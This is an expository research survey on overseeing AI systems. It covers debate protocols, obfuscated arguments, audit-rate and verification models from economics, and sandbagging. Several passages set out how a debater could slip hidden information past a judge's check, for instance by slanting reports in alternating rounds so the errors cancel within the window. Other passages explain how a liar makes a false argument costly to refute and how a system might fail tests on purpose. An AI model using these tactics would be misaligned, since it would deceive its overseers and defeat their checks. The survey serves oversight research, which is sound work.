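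Debate needs no such payment formula, because winning is the reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that their protocol defines a zero-sum game for each question. If the honest side can win with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent, it must do at least that well in every equilibrium. The proof guarantee therefore implies an economic prediction about the verdict. It does not imply that training will find an equilibrium, or that a winning debater will argue as the designers intended. Several strategies may win equally often, and the game gives a debater no reason to prefer the intended one.

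### What else can a winning argument convey?

Holland and colleagues study how a debater might use this freedom. Their framework, strategic interactive oversight, treats a debate both as a test of a claim and as a communication channel. In one example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but picks its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater pursues its hidden aim only through strategies that keep its chance of winning above some level.

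One formal model adds a hidden fact Q, which is either +1 or −1, to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate with random human answers. In each round the builder must report a probability, such as the share of raters who would see a flaw. It makes an honest estimate and then adds a small shift, ΔQ, so all its reports are slightly too high if Q is +1 and slightly too low if Q is −1. The critic makes its own estimate and objects only if the builder's report differs from it by more than sampling error would explain.

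Holland and colleagues prove, without running experiments, that there is a trade-off between winning and conveying Q. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150K, the builder's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. The information about Q in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until the transcript reveals a substantial share of what there is to know about Q, just as enough flips reveal which way a slightly unfair coin leans. With a larger Δ, each round conveys more, but the critic becomes more likely to object and win.

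This particular channel seems narrow. With K = 1, the safe limit for Δ is 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after almost six million rounds. A debater that chooses among arguments can convey far more in a single message, up to about 4.3 bits in the earlier example with twenty genuine faults. An appendix by Holland and colleagues has a simple case of this kind, in which a search program may return any correct item from a list, and the part of the list it favors gives some information about Q. The main theorems do not cover a free choice of arguments.

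The measure also counts true information about Q, and a judge with correct beliefs can always ignore what she does not need. It therefore describes leaks better than manipulation. A leak is harmful when the judge should not know something, such as who wrote the code in a blind review. A model of manipulation would also have to include how the judge misreads the slant. Holland and colleagues mention a hidden aim of moving the judge towards a chosen belief, but they do not analyse it.

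One remedy is to let the critic object to a pattern as well as to a single report, by asking the judge to average the builder's errors over the last W rounds. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant slant, so the judge can detect slants down to about 1/(d√W). An honest builder with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, while a builder that uses a constant slant of at least this size wins with probability at most 1/150. With a window of 100 rounds, the critic can catch slants a tenth as large as with a window of one round, but each such challenge needs about 200 times as many human answers.

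If the window covers the whole debate, a constant slant that escapes detection can convey almost nothing about Q. However, the check tests the average error, so a builder could slant its reports up in odd rounds and down in even rounds when Q is +1, and do the reverse when Q is −1. The errors would then cancel within the window, and a reader who knew the pattern could still recover Q. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the constant slant they studied, not that it rules out other hidden information in the transcript.

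## What happens when a false argument is too costly to refute?

In the debate over 1,024 test times, the critic wins because it can add up the numbers and identify the half that contains the error. If finding the error took too much work, the false total would stand. Economists call it obfuscation when someone deliberately makes information hard to use. They have mostly studied it in markets, where sellers make shopping slow or confusing and leave buyers worse off.

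### Why would a seller make its price hard to learn?

Sellers can all charge more when buyers find it hard to compare prices. This shared benefit doesn't explain obfuscation, because sellers who could agree to confuse buyers could instead agree to charge more. *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) shows why a seller acting alone would make comparison harder. In the model, several sellers offer the same product. Some buyers learn every price without spending any time, while the rest spend time on each visit to a seller and then decide whether to visit another. A seller can secretly lengthen its visits, for instance by adding screens that buyers must click through before they see the final price.

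A shop benefits from making visits longer if each extra hour of shopping is more unpleasant for the buyer than the one before. Suppose t hours of shopping cost a buyer $10 × t², and a normal visit takes one hour. The first visit costs $10 and a second adds $30, so a buyer who expects to save $35 at another shop will go there. If the first shop makes its visit last an hour and a half, the second visit adds $40, which is more than the expected saving, so the buyer stays.

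In equilibrium, the highest price can't be below what a monopolist would charge, because the firm charging it could raise it slightly and lengthen customers' visits just enough to keep them from leaving. Buyers then pay more and lose time. A monopolist would have no reason to obfuscate in this model, so competition causes the problem.

An engineer who wants a second opinion on an AI system's advice is in a similar position, because a long first explanation leaves her less willing to read another. Faster reading might not help her. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, when shoppers' visits require less time, firms add delay to make up for it. An AI system might likewise write longer reports once engineers had a tool to summarise them, if training rewarded this.

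Ellison and Wolitzky contrast their model with Bruce Carlin's 2009 model, in which buyers see only how complicated the market is on average and then learn either all the prices or none. One firm's complexity therefore also discourages its rivals' customers from learning prices. Similarly, engineers who find AI reports long on average might stop reading even the clear ones.

### Should a judge treat complexity as a bad sign?

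A judge who reads silence as bad news might want to treat a needlessly complicated report the same way. That works best when bad senders complicate more than good ones. Malenko (2020), in slides discussing an economic model of complexity, describes one situation where this happens. If the judge cannot observe how complex a report is, bad senders have more reason than good ones to complicate it, because they gain when the judge confuses the two.

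If the judge can observe complexity, a bad sender does better to match the complexity of good senders' reports. *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) studies this case, assuming that copying is easy. Good and bad senders then choose the same complexity, so the judge learns nothing from that choice. The paper focuses on the equilibrium that good senders prefer, since bad senders have to follow them. Even good senders may prefer complicated reports, depending on what the judge would do without any report.

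Suppose the engineer approves a change if it is at least as likely to be sound as faulty. She notices a warning sign in 95% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones when the report is clear, but in 60% of faulty changes and 40% of sound ones when it is complicated.

| Share of changes that are sound | With clear reports, she approves | With complicated reports, she approves |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% of sound changes, 5% of faulty ones | Everything |
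| 30% | 95% of sound changes, 5% of faulty ones | Nothing |

If 90% of changes are sound, a change with a warning sign in a complicated report is still 86% likely to be sound, so the reviewer approves it. A complicated report therefore raises even a sound change's chance of approval from 95% to 100%. If only 30% of changes are sound, a change with no warning sign in a complicated report is only 39% likely to be sound. The reviewer rejects it, so a builder with a sound change needs to write a clear report.

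Perez-Richet and Prady find the same pattern more generally. Let p be the share of good products, ωᵥ the loss from wrongly approving a bad one and ωᵣ the loss from wrongly rejecting a good one. If (1 − p)ωᵥ is greater than pωᵣ, the judge leans towards rejection, and senders simplify their reports. If it is smaller, the judge leans towards approval, and senders may complicate their reports beyond the natural level for a good product. For example, they do so if the judge could never understand the product very well anyway.

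An AI system with a good record may gain more from complexity than one with a poor record. If 90% of its changes are sound, and missing a fault is as bad as rejecting a sound change, an engineer who can't check a change expects a loss of 0.1 from approving it and 0.9 from rejecting it, and so leans towards approval. If missing a fault is 20 times as bad as rejecting a sound change, the expected loss from approving rises to 2. The engineer then leans towards rejection, and the system does better to be clear.

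Some subjects are also hard to explain simply. *When Competence Hurts Revelation of Complex Information* analyses a sender whose success in communicating depends partly on how complex the facts are and how competent the judge is. An unclear message there does not necessarily mean that the facts are bad for the sender, and a more competent judge can even end up with less information than a slightly less competent one. The engineer can fairly hold complexity against a sender only if she has reason to think it could have given a simpler accurate report, much as she can hold silence against it only if it probably has evidence.

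It is hard to tell whether a real firm has made its information more complicated than necessary, but in a laboratory game researchers can fix the incentives, measure the complexity and ask players what they believe. Many receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment trusted senders who stayed silent. If people are as trusting of senders who make information complex, those senders gain more from complexity than the models above predict, because the models assume a judge who draws the right conclusions.

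### What if one debater can blur the other's evidence?

A debater can also try to make its opponent's case harder to use. *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) compares two rules for the second speaker. In a constructive debate, the second speaker can add information but cannot hide what the first has revealed. In a toxic debate, the second speaker can only blur what the first has revealed, for example with scandal or ridicule. Both speakers commit beforehand to plans that the audience knows.

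When one side's gain is the other's loss, constructive debate reveals the truth and toxic debate reveals nothing. Suppose 30 of every 100 changes are sound, the builder wants approvals, and the critic wants rejections. In a constructive debate, the builder can guarantee 30 approvals by revealing everything, and the critic can limit approvals to 30 by doing the same. Neither can do better, so the engineer approves the 30 sound changes.

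In a toxic debate, the engineer learns nothing, whichever side speaks first. If the builder goes first, the critic can obscure everything the builder reveals. If the critic goes first, it can say nothing useful, leaving the builder with nothing to work with. Toxic debate therefore favors whichever side the engineer would choose by default. Here, she would reject every change, but if 60 of 100 changes were sound, she would approve all 100.

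Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also consider preferences that are not zero-sum. Toxic debate still reveals nothing if both sides are risk-averse. More generally, it can never leave the audience better informed than constructive debate, unless the two kinds of debate give both sides the same payoffs.

AI debate keeps a transcript of both sides' messages, so neither debater can erase the other's evidence. But a debater could hide that evidence among more material than the judge has time to read. A rule against this works only if someone can tell a confusing argument from an honest one, and sometimes even the debaters cannot show the judge the difference.

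### How can a debater hide an error it cannot find itself?

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They had already devised rules against several dishonest tactics. To deal with ambiguity, for example, a debater could question a saved copy of its opponent about what an earlier statement meant. But they found no solution to what they called obfuscated arguments. In such an argument:

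- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- Only a few of the many steps are wrong, but those few are enough to make the argument fail.
- Neither debater knows which steps they are.

One simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick mathematical test shows that it has factors, without revealing them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none. The debater picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that this is wrong but cannot tell which half to attack. If it could always name the half that contains the smaller factor, it could find that factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

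Questioning a saved copy of the liar doesn't help here, because the liar doesn't know where the flaw is either. A liar who did know might contradict itself when questioned.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a proof about the test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They were more worried about the physics debates. As far as they could tell, a debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

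A debater can use a general recipe to make a false argument hard to refute. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it. If the answer is wrong, the flaw is equally likely to lie in the subclaim or in the step from the subclaim to the answer. If the debater can split each part in the same way ten times, there are 1,024 places where the flaw might be, and the opponent has at best a 50% chance of picking the flawed part at each split.

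A judge could reject every long argument that fails if any one step is wrong, but honest arguments can also have this structure. Barnes and Christiano give an honest argument that already had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, so the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

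In both cases, one debater tells the judge that the argument is sound and the other replies that there must be a mistake somewhere. Checking a few steps does little to show who is right. If one of 1,024 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random finds the error about 2% of the time.

An honest debater could respond by convincing the judge that its opponent would have found any real flaw. In a debate about whether code is flawed, for example, it might show that the opponent has found similar flaws many times before. But the debater may not know whether its opponent would have found a real flaw, or may know this only from long experience that it cannot put into an argument.

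In the economic models, obfuscation makes checking harder for the judge, but somebody else usually knows the truth. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, well-informed buyers see every price no matter how long visits take, and each seller knows its own price. In debate, an obfuscated argument is hard for both the judge and the honest opponent to check, and the liar may know no more than anyone else about where the flaw is. A critic's failure to name an error therefore does not show that the argument is sound, and adding another critic of the same ability may not help.

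Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checking to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. This greatly reduces what debate can establish. Debaters limited to polynomial time could establish only claims whose whole proof a debater could write out, instead of everything in PSPACE. Doubly-efficient debate adopts that restriction by requiring the builder to write out every step.

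### Can a critic win without finding the flaw?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol in which the critic only has to express reasonable doubt. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which corrects an error in the main theorem. They call the builder the prover and the critic the estimator.

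1. The builder splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The critic gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The builder picks a subclaim and states whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim and repeats these steps. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true.

The builder gains if it correctly says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low, and loses if it gets this wrong. The larger the critic's error, the more the builder gains by correcting it. Suppose the builder offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and nobody knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the builder picks one and objects that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average it earns nothing from the obfuscation.

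A dishonest critic could try to doubt everything. Suppose it gives a true claim a 20% chance of being true. If its probabilities for the subclaims imply a much higher chance, the builder earns a reward for predicting the inconsistency. Otherwise, some of those probabilities must also be too low, and the builder can take one of those subclaims to the next round. In the last round, the critic's probability is compared with the judge's own answer. The stakes grow with each round so that an honest builder's final gain outweighs its earlier losses.

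This defence of the honest builder fails if small errors about individual steps can add up to a large error about the whole claim. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 steps, all of which must be correct. The critic can say that exactly one step is wrong but that it doesn't know which. It then gives each step a 99% chance of being correct and the whole claim no chance. These probabilities are consistent, and each step's is only one percentage point too low, so the builder can earn very little by showing that it is right.

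Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest builder's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. For the argument with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100. The original theorem was wrong because it measured errors in each subclaim's probability given the answers to other subclaims, and the corrected theorem uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

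The builder can win with a true claim if it has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim. The judge's protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability, because a suitable critic can keep the builder's average reward low either way. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments for true claims as well as false ones.

In software, a builder could make its case more stable by supplying many overlapping tests. Even if the critic doubts that any one test proves much, the tests together can still be strong evidence. If the builder instead puts all the logic into one enormous function, the critic can call the function unreliable without naming a bug.

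The guarantee has two practical limits. First, the critic's computing needs are multiplied by a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Second, the proof shows only that a suitable critic exists. Its procedure for building the critic requires the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find a good critic some other way.

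The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, and the critic's winning strategy may depend on the builder's strategy. The two models need similar knowledge and abilities. In the discussion below the announcement, Irving acknowledged that a much stronger builder could steer the debate in ways the critic could not defend against.

### Does this solve the practical problem?

Commenting on the announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The difficulty had always been telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. An overseer can avoid accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then it rejects some true claims. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

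Jacob Pfau replied that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments might not have realised that such arguments don't necessarily let false claims win. He suggested that the result should change those people's views significantly. Irving agreed with Barnes and added that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too small or too shallow to detect the problem.

Barnes's objection seems right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede its main point in their 2026 paper, writing that some true claims may have only delicate arguments, even when both debaters know the answer. Nobody yet knows how common these claims are. Barnes acknowledges that obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct in practice, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent evidence.

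Pfau proposed a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge does not, and they argue over whether it uses a particular theorem. The dishonest debater can offer a different correct proof, so the honest one has to appeal to what mathematicians would find natural. Pfau noted that it's unclear what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

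### When can one random check catch a lie?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol that handles the same kind of stable arguments, but the critic no longer has to estimate probabilities. In the paper's example, an AI system writes a social science paper and must justify one of its assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

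Suppose there are 99 such papers and the builder claims that 66 of them support the assumption. If most of the 99 don't, then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random, without knowing which papers are suspect, has at least a 17/66 chance (about 1/4) of finding a false claim. With eleven independent picks, the critic would find at least one false claim more than 95% of the time.

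If the builder claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false claim about a paper is enough to change the result. The critic might have to check all 50 papers to rule that out. Under the protocol, the critic can instead object that the argument is too sensitive to a single false claim, and if the objection is correct, the builder loses immediately.

| What the builder claims | Fewest false answers if the conclusion is wrong | Chance that one random check finds a false answer | Sensitivity (ρ) |
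|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 of 99, and a majority is enough | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 of 99, and a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 90 of 99, and a majority is enough | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |
| All 99, and every one is essential | 1 | 1% | 99 |

The last column shows the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A group of the builder's answers to the subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing every answer in it would change the conclusion. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition.

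With 66 papers in favor, the smallest sensitive blocks contain 17 of the 66 answers, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 in favor, each of the 50 answers is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

The critic also uses the weights to choose which answer to check, picking each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, reversing all the builder's false answers would make every answer true and so correct the conclusion. The false answers therefore form a sensitive block with a total weight of at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

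Checking one paper may require its own debate. The builder then splits its claim about that paper into subclaims, and the critic picks again. After d rounds the judge decides a single question, and the critic has caught a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64, so 191 separate debates would catch a liar at least 95% of the time. Each debate needs at most one human judgement, whereas checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or almost a million. But the number of debates grows quickly with depth, and ten rounds with ρ = 4 would need more than three million for the same confidence.

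Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, so neither has to predict what the other will do. A builder with a true claim and a sufficiently stable argument always wins. When the claim is false, the critic's method works against any builder and on each individual question, whereas the critic in prover-estimator debate may need a strategy tailored to the particular builder. Li and colleagues expect the new arrangement to make training more stable, but they did not train any models.

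The reward for honesty in a single debate can still be small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest builder wins every time, but a liar may win up to 63 times out of 64, and training would have to detect that difference. The protocol also assumes that the judge can verify how the subclaims bear on the conclusion. A builder who could choose which 99 papers counted might leave out the unfavorable ones without lying about any paper on the list.

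### Could a better protocol accept delicate arguments?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Suppose a checker has to be right at least 95% of the time, whatever the human answers are. If each step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions. For the claim about 50 papers out of 99, that means at least 45 questions. This minimum counts the critic's questions about how people would judge a step together with the judge's questions.

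The proof starts with a checker that asks too few questions. Such a checker must rarely look at some sensitive block, a set of answers whose reversal would change the correct conclusion. If those answers were reversed, the checker would usually see the same evidence and reach the same verdict, so it would be wrong too often with either the original answers or the reversed ones.

The result explains why delicate arguments are hard to accept safely, but it does not apply to a critic who has some other way to locate errors. Barnes points out that mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a step in a proof is right, because they have concepts that match the structure of the argument. A protocol might accept long, delicate arguments if it could establish that the debaters have this ability for the argument at hand. Li and colleagues also suggest using the limits on the builder's own computing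 power. Neither idea has yet led to a protocol.

Software often depends on arguments that fail if any one step is wrong. If a program is safe only when all of its 1,024 modules are safe, the claim that it is safe has a sensitivity of 1,024. More tests make the claim about each module more reliable, but they do not lower the sensitivity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for claims that depend on every step, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An engineer could then have a computer check a proof that no module frees the same block of memory twice, and use debate for questions such as whether the program is easy enough to maintain.

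## How should an overseer use a limited ability to check?

In AI debate, an opponent who knows where the error lies can lead the judge to the one fact worth checking, but an engineer who oversees a single AI system has to decide what to check and how often. Economists have worked out good rules for both decisions, although many of these rules assume that a liar wants to avoid getting caught.

### Which part of a claim should the engineer check?

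*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one of two things that a speaker knows. Suppose a change to a program has two modules, and the quality of each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the other. The change should be released if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The AI builder knows both numbers and always wants the change released. The engineer has time to examine only one module, and doing so shows her its exact quality.

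If she ignores the builder, she can examine the first module every time and approve the change if that module's quality is at least 1/2. She is then wrong in a quarter of cases. For example, she wrongly approves a change with qualities 0.6 and 0.1 and wrongly rejects one with 0.4 and 0.9.

Letting the builder pick the module helps her only if she also raises her standard, z. She wrongly approves a change if one module reaches z but the sum is below 1, which happens with probability (1 − z)². She wrongly rejects a change if neither module reaches z but the sum is at least 1, which happens with probability (2z − 1)²/2. At z = 1/2, her total probability of error is still 1/4, because the builder can always point to its better module. The total is smallest at z = 2/3, where it is 1/6.

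No other rule does better, even one that uses chance. Suppose one change is good, with module qualities (0.6, 0.6), and two are bad, with (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6). A builder can say anything about either bad change that it could say about the good one. If the engineer then rejects the change, she is wrong about the good one. If she approves it after examining the first module, she would also approve (0.6, 0.2), and if she approves it after examining the second, she would also approve (0.2, 0.6). The probabilities of error for the three changes therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein sort half of all possible changes into such groups of three, so the average error within that half is at least 1/3 and the overall error is at least 1/6.

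The table compares several ways to use a single check. The last two rows extend Glazer and Rubinstein's model with a critic who knows both numbers and wants rejection.

| How the engineer uses her one check | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| She always examines the same module and requires 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The builder states both numbers, and she examines one module at random | 1/4 |
| The builder picks the module, and she requires 2/3 | 1/6 |
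| A critic picks the module, and she requires 1/3 | 1/6 |
| The builder states both numbers, and a critic picks the one to examine | 0 |

A critic who only picks the module to test is no more useful than the builder. The errors disappear when the builder makes claims that the critic can refute, as in the earlier example with five test results. Without a critic, the engineer can only test the same claims at random, so a builder who lies about one module goes undetected half the time.

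Random checks do help with some other questions. Suppose release is right if at least two of three test results are good, and the engineer can look up only one. The builder names two results that it says are good, and she tosses a coin to decide which to look up. She is wrong only when exactly one result is good, and then only half the time. If the eight possible combinations of good and bad results are equally likely, she makes an average of 1.5 errors across them, compared with 2 under the best rule without a coin.

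Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that the listener doesn't need to commit to an optimal rule in advance in order to follow it, at least when there are two aspects with finitely many possible values. In the equilibrium they construct, she could not gain by checking something else. But that equilibrium depends on speakers with hopeless cases lying anyway. If none of them lied, the engineer could trust the builder's claim that the module it named reaches 2/3, and she would learn more by examining the other one. Builders would then start to lie about the module they named.

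### How often must the engineer check?

In that model, a liar who gets caught loses only the approval. An overseer who can also punish lies does not need to check every claim.

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asked when an investor should pay to verify what a firm has earned. Only the firm sees its earnings. If the payment to the investor varied among unchecked reports, the firm would always choose the report that required the smallest payment. All unchecked reports must therefore require the same payment, say $50. The firm must also pay less than $50 after a check, or it would never ask for one. When checks follow a fixed rule, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays $50 if it earns enough, and otherwise declares bankruptcy and lets the investor inspect its books.

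The investor thus checks only the reports that save the firm money. As long as an AI system gains from approval, the engineer can likewise check only its claims that code is safe and accept its reports of faults.

Townsend then showed that random checks can be better for both sides. A firm with high earnings that falsely declared bankruptcy could lose everything in the check, so it would stay honest even if a check were less than certain. The same reasoning gives a minimum audit rate. Suppose an undetected lie gains the system g, a detected one costs it P, and a check detects a lie with probability d. If the engineer checks a share a of "safe" reports, a lie earns g with probability 1 − ad and loses P with probability ad. Lying doesn't pay if

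a ≥ g / (d(g + P))

With g = 1, P = 4 and d = 0.5, she has to check at least 40% of the reports. In the table, g stays at 1 and the other values vary.

| Cost of a detected lie (P) | Chance that a check detects it (d) | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.1 | No rate is high enough |
| 99 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 99 | 0.1 | 10% |

As the penalty grows, the audit rate can fall towards zero, as Townsend noted for a firm whose possible loss has no limit. But a larger penalty does not reduce the average loss to honest systems from false flags. If a check catches a lie with probability d and wrongly flags a sound change with probability f, then at the minimum audit rate an honest system with sound code loses a share f/d of its gain on average. If checks catch half of the lies and flag a tenth of the sound changes, that share is 20%. Making checks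 rarer and the penalty larger concentrates the same average loss on fewer honest reports.

The engineer should also check a claim more often if it earns the system more. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this for applicants for benefits or credit, but the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose the report "needs rework" earns a system 1 point, "ready for testing" earns 2 and "ready for release" earns 4, and a detected lie deducts 10. If checks always detect lies, the engineer needs to check just over 10% of the "testing" reports and just over 30% of the "release" reports. A system whose code needs rework would then earn slightly less on average from either lie than the 1 point it gets for an honest report.

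At rates of exactly 10% and 30%, agents would do equally well by lying or being honest. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the auditor, so she has to set her rates slightly higher. An exact optimum may not exist, because she could always move a little closer to 10% and 30%. They also find that, under some assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting her rates to the mix of reports she receives.

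### Can the overseer check almost nothing?

If larger penalties always allow fewer checks, the best policy is to check very rarely and impose enormous penalties. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem with rewards. It studies a customer who pays an AI company for a good model when the company can secretly run a cheaper one. In the simplest example, the good model is worth 2 to the customer and costs the company 1 to run. The cheap model costs nothing to run and is worth nothing to the customer. The customer can pay 1 for an inspection that reveals which model the company used.

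A customer who always inspects gains nothing, because the good model and the inspection together cost 2, which is all the good model is worth to them. A customer who inspects 1% of the time, and pays 100 only when an inspection finds the good model, gains 0.99. Inspecting less often and paying more would always increase the gain, so there is no best contract.

Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and suggest two restrictions. With either one, a best contract exists again. Under the first, the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate. Under the second, the payment after an inspection cannot be higher than the payment without one. The customer in the example again gains nothing under the second restriction, so the large gain came entirely from the unlimited payment.

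If penalties are limited, the overseer can reward honest admissions. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a prize that goes to one of several applicants, where a winner who lied faces a limited penalty. With many applicants, the best rule draws the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it. Shortlisting some weak applicants gives all weak applicants a reason to be honest. For example, if a lying winner keeps a quarter of the prize's value, a weak applicant will stay honest only if honesty gives them at least a quarter of a strong applicant's chance of winning.

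Similarly, the engineer can audit less often by rewarding the system for admitting that its code is faulty. If the reward is h, the required audit rate falls to (g − h)/(d(g + P)). In the example with a 40% audit rate, a reward of 0.5 lowers the rate to 20%. The reward must stay below g, or the system would have no reason to write sound code.

### Which of several systems should the overseer check?

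Several AI systems may compete for one thing, such as a release slot, and each may overstate its case. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) ask whom to check when the overseer can verify any claim at a cost but cannot use payments. Under the best rule, the overseer names a favored agent and a threshold in advance. If everybody else reports a value below the threshold, the favored agent wins without a check. Otherwise the overseer checks whoever reports the highest value, and that agent wins only if the check confirms the report.

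Suppose system A is the favored agent and the threshold is 7. If B reports 5 and C reports 6, A gets the slot and the overseer checks no one. If C reports 8 and A reports 6, the overseer checks C. B and C can win only after a check, so exaggeration never helps them. A can win without a check, but only the others' reports determine whether it does.

Honesty therefore remains the best strategy for each system even if it knows what the others will report. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) prove in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* that the overseer loses nothing in this setting by requiring this stronger kind of honesty. This helps when AI systems can read each other's messages, but it doesn't rule out collusion, because B and C could both report 0 so that A gets the slot.

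### When does the overseer gain from commitment?

An overseer who only has to interpret evidence may not need to commit to a policy in advance. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) considers a sender who always wants a higher reward and chooses which pieces of genuine evidence to show. It compares a judge who sets the reward after seeing the evidence with one who commits to a reward policy beforehand. Both judges reach the same outcome under natural conditions on the evidence, provided the truth has some slight advantage over other reports. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) extended the result to a broader class of problems, according to Bergemann and colleagues. In the earlier calculation about a sender who may have no evidence, the judge likewise gained nothing by committing to read silence more harshly than was warranted.

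In an experiment, however, commitment raised the senders' rewards and helped the judges evaluate them more accurately, according to *Evidence games lying aversion and commitment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Bates White. The researchers attribute this to an aversion to lying, which leads some people to reveal bad evidence even when doing so is against their interest. A judge who can commit can design rewards with these people in mind.

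Commitment matters more when a check is expensive. Suppose a check costs the engineer 1, releasing faulty code costs her 20, and a check finds a fault half the time. Without commitment, she will check a "safe" report only if at least 10% of such reports are false, since 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1. In equilibrium, the system lies just often enough that 10% of "safe" reports are false, and each one costs her 2 on average. If she can commit to checking slightly more than 40% of "safe" reports, with g = 1 and P = 4 as before, the system stops lying and her average cost falls to about 0.4. As in the debate over test times, she then has to keep checking even though the system is honest, which is difficult.

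Software makes part of this commitment easy to keep, because a program can pick reports at random and send them for review whatever the engineer thinks of them. It is harder to commit to acting on the result when that means delaying a release. Bergemann and colleagues treat the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as commitments of this kind, since each makes deployment depend on how capable a model turns out to be. But a company can revise its policy under pressure, so these commitments are weaker than the ones in the theory.

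### What if a system can hide its abilities?

If a policy depends on test scores, a system may have a reason to fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues analyse sandbagging using a framework in which the overseer does not know the system's abilities or preferences.

The overseer first commits to a rule. The system then makes a "report", which could be a test score, an interview or its behaviour during a trial period. Under the rule, this report determines the system's instructions, rewards and permissions. Finally, the system learns more about the task and acts. The system can therefore deviate twice, by deliberately failing a test and later using the ability it hid.

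The framework builds on partial verification, an idea from a 1986 paper by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, in which the claims a party can make depend on what is true of it. Bergemann and colleagues combine this with their assumption that systems can hide abilities but not fake them. They then prove a revelation principle. If an overseer can achieve an outcome with some rule, she can also achieve it with a rule under which every system reports honestly and follows its instructions. For example, if a strong system would deliberately fail a test to get certain permissions, she can rewrite the rule to give it the same permissions for an honest score.

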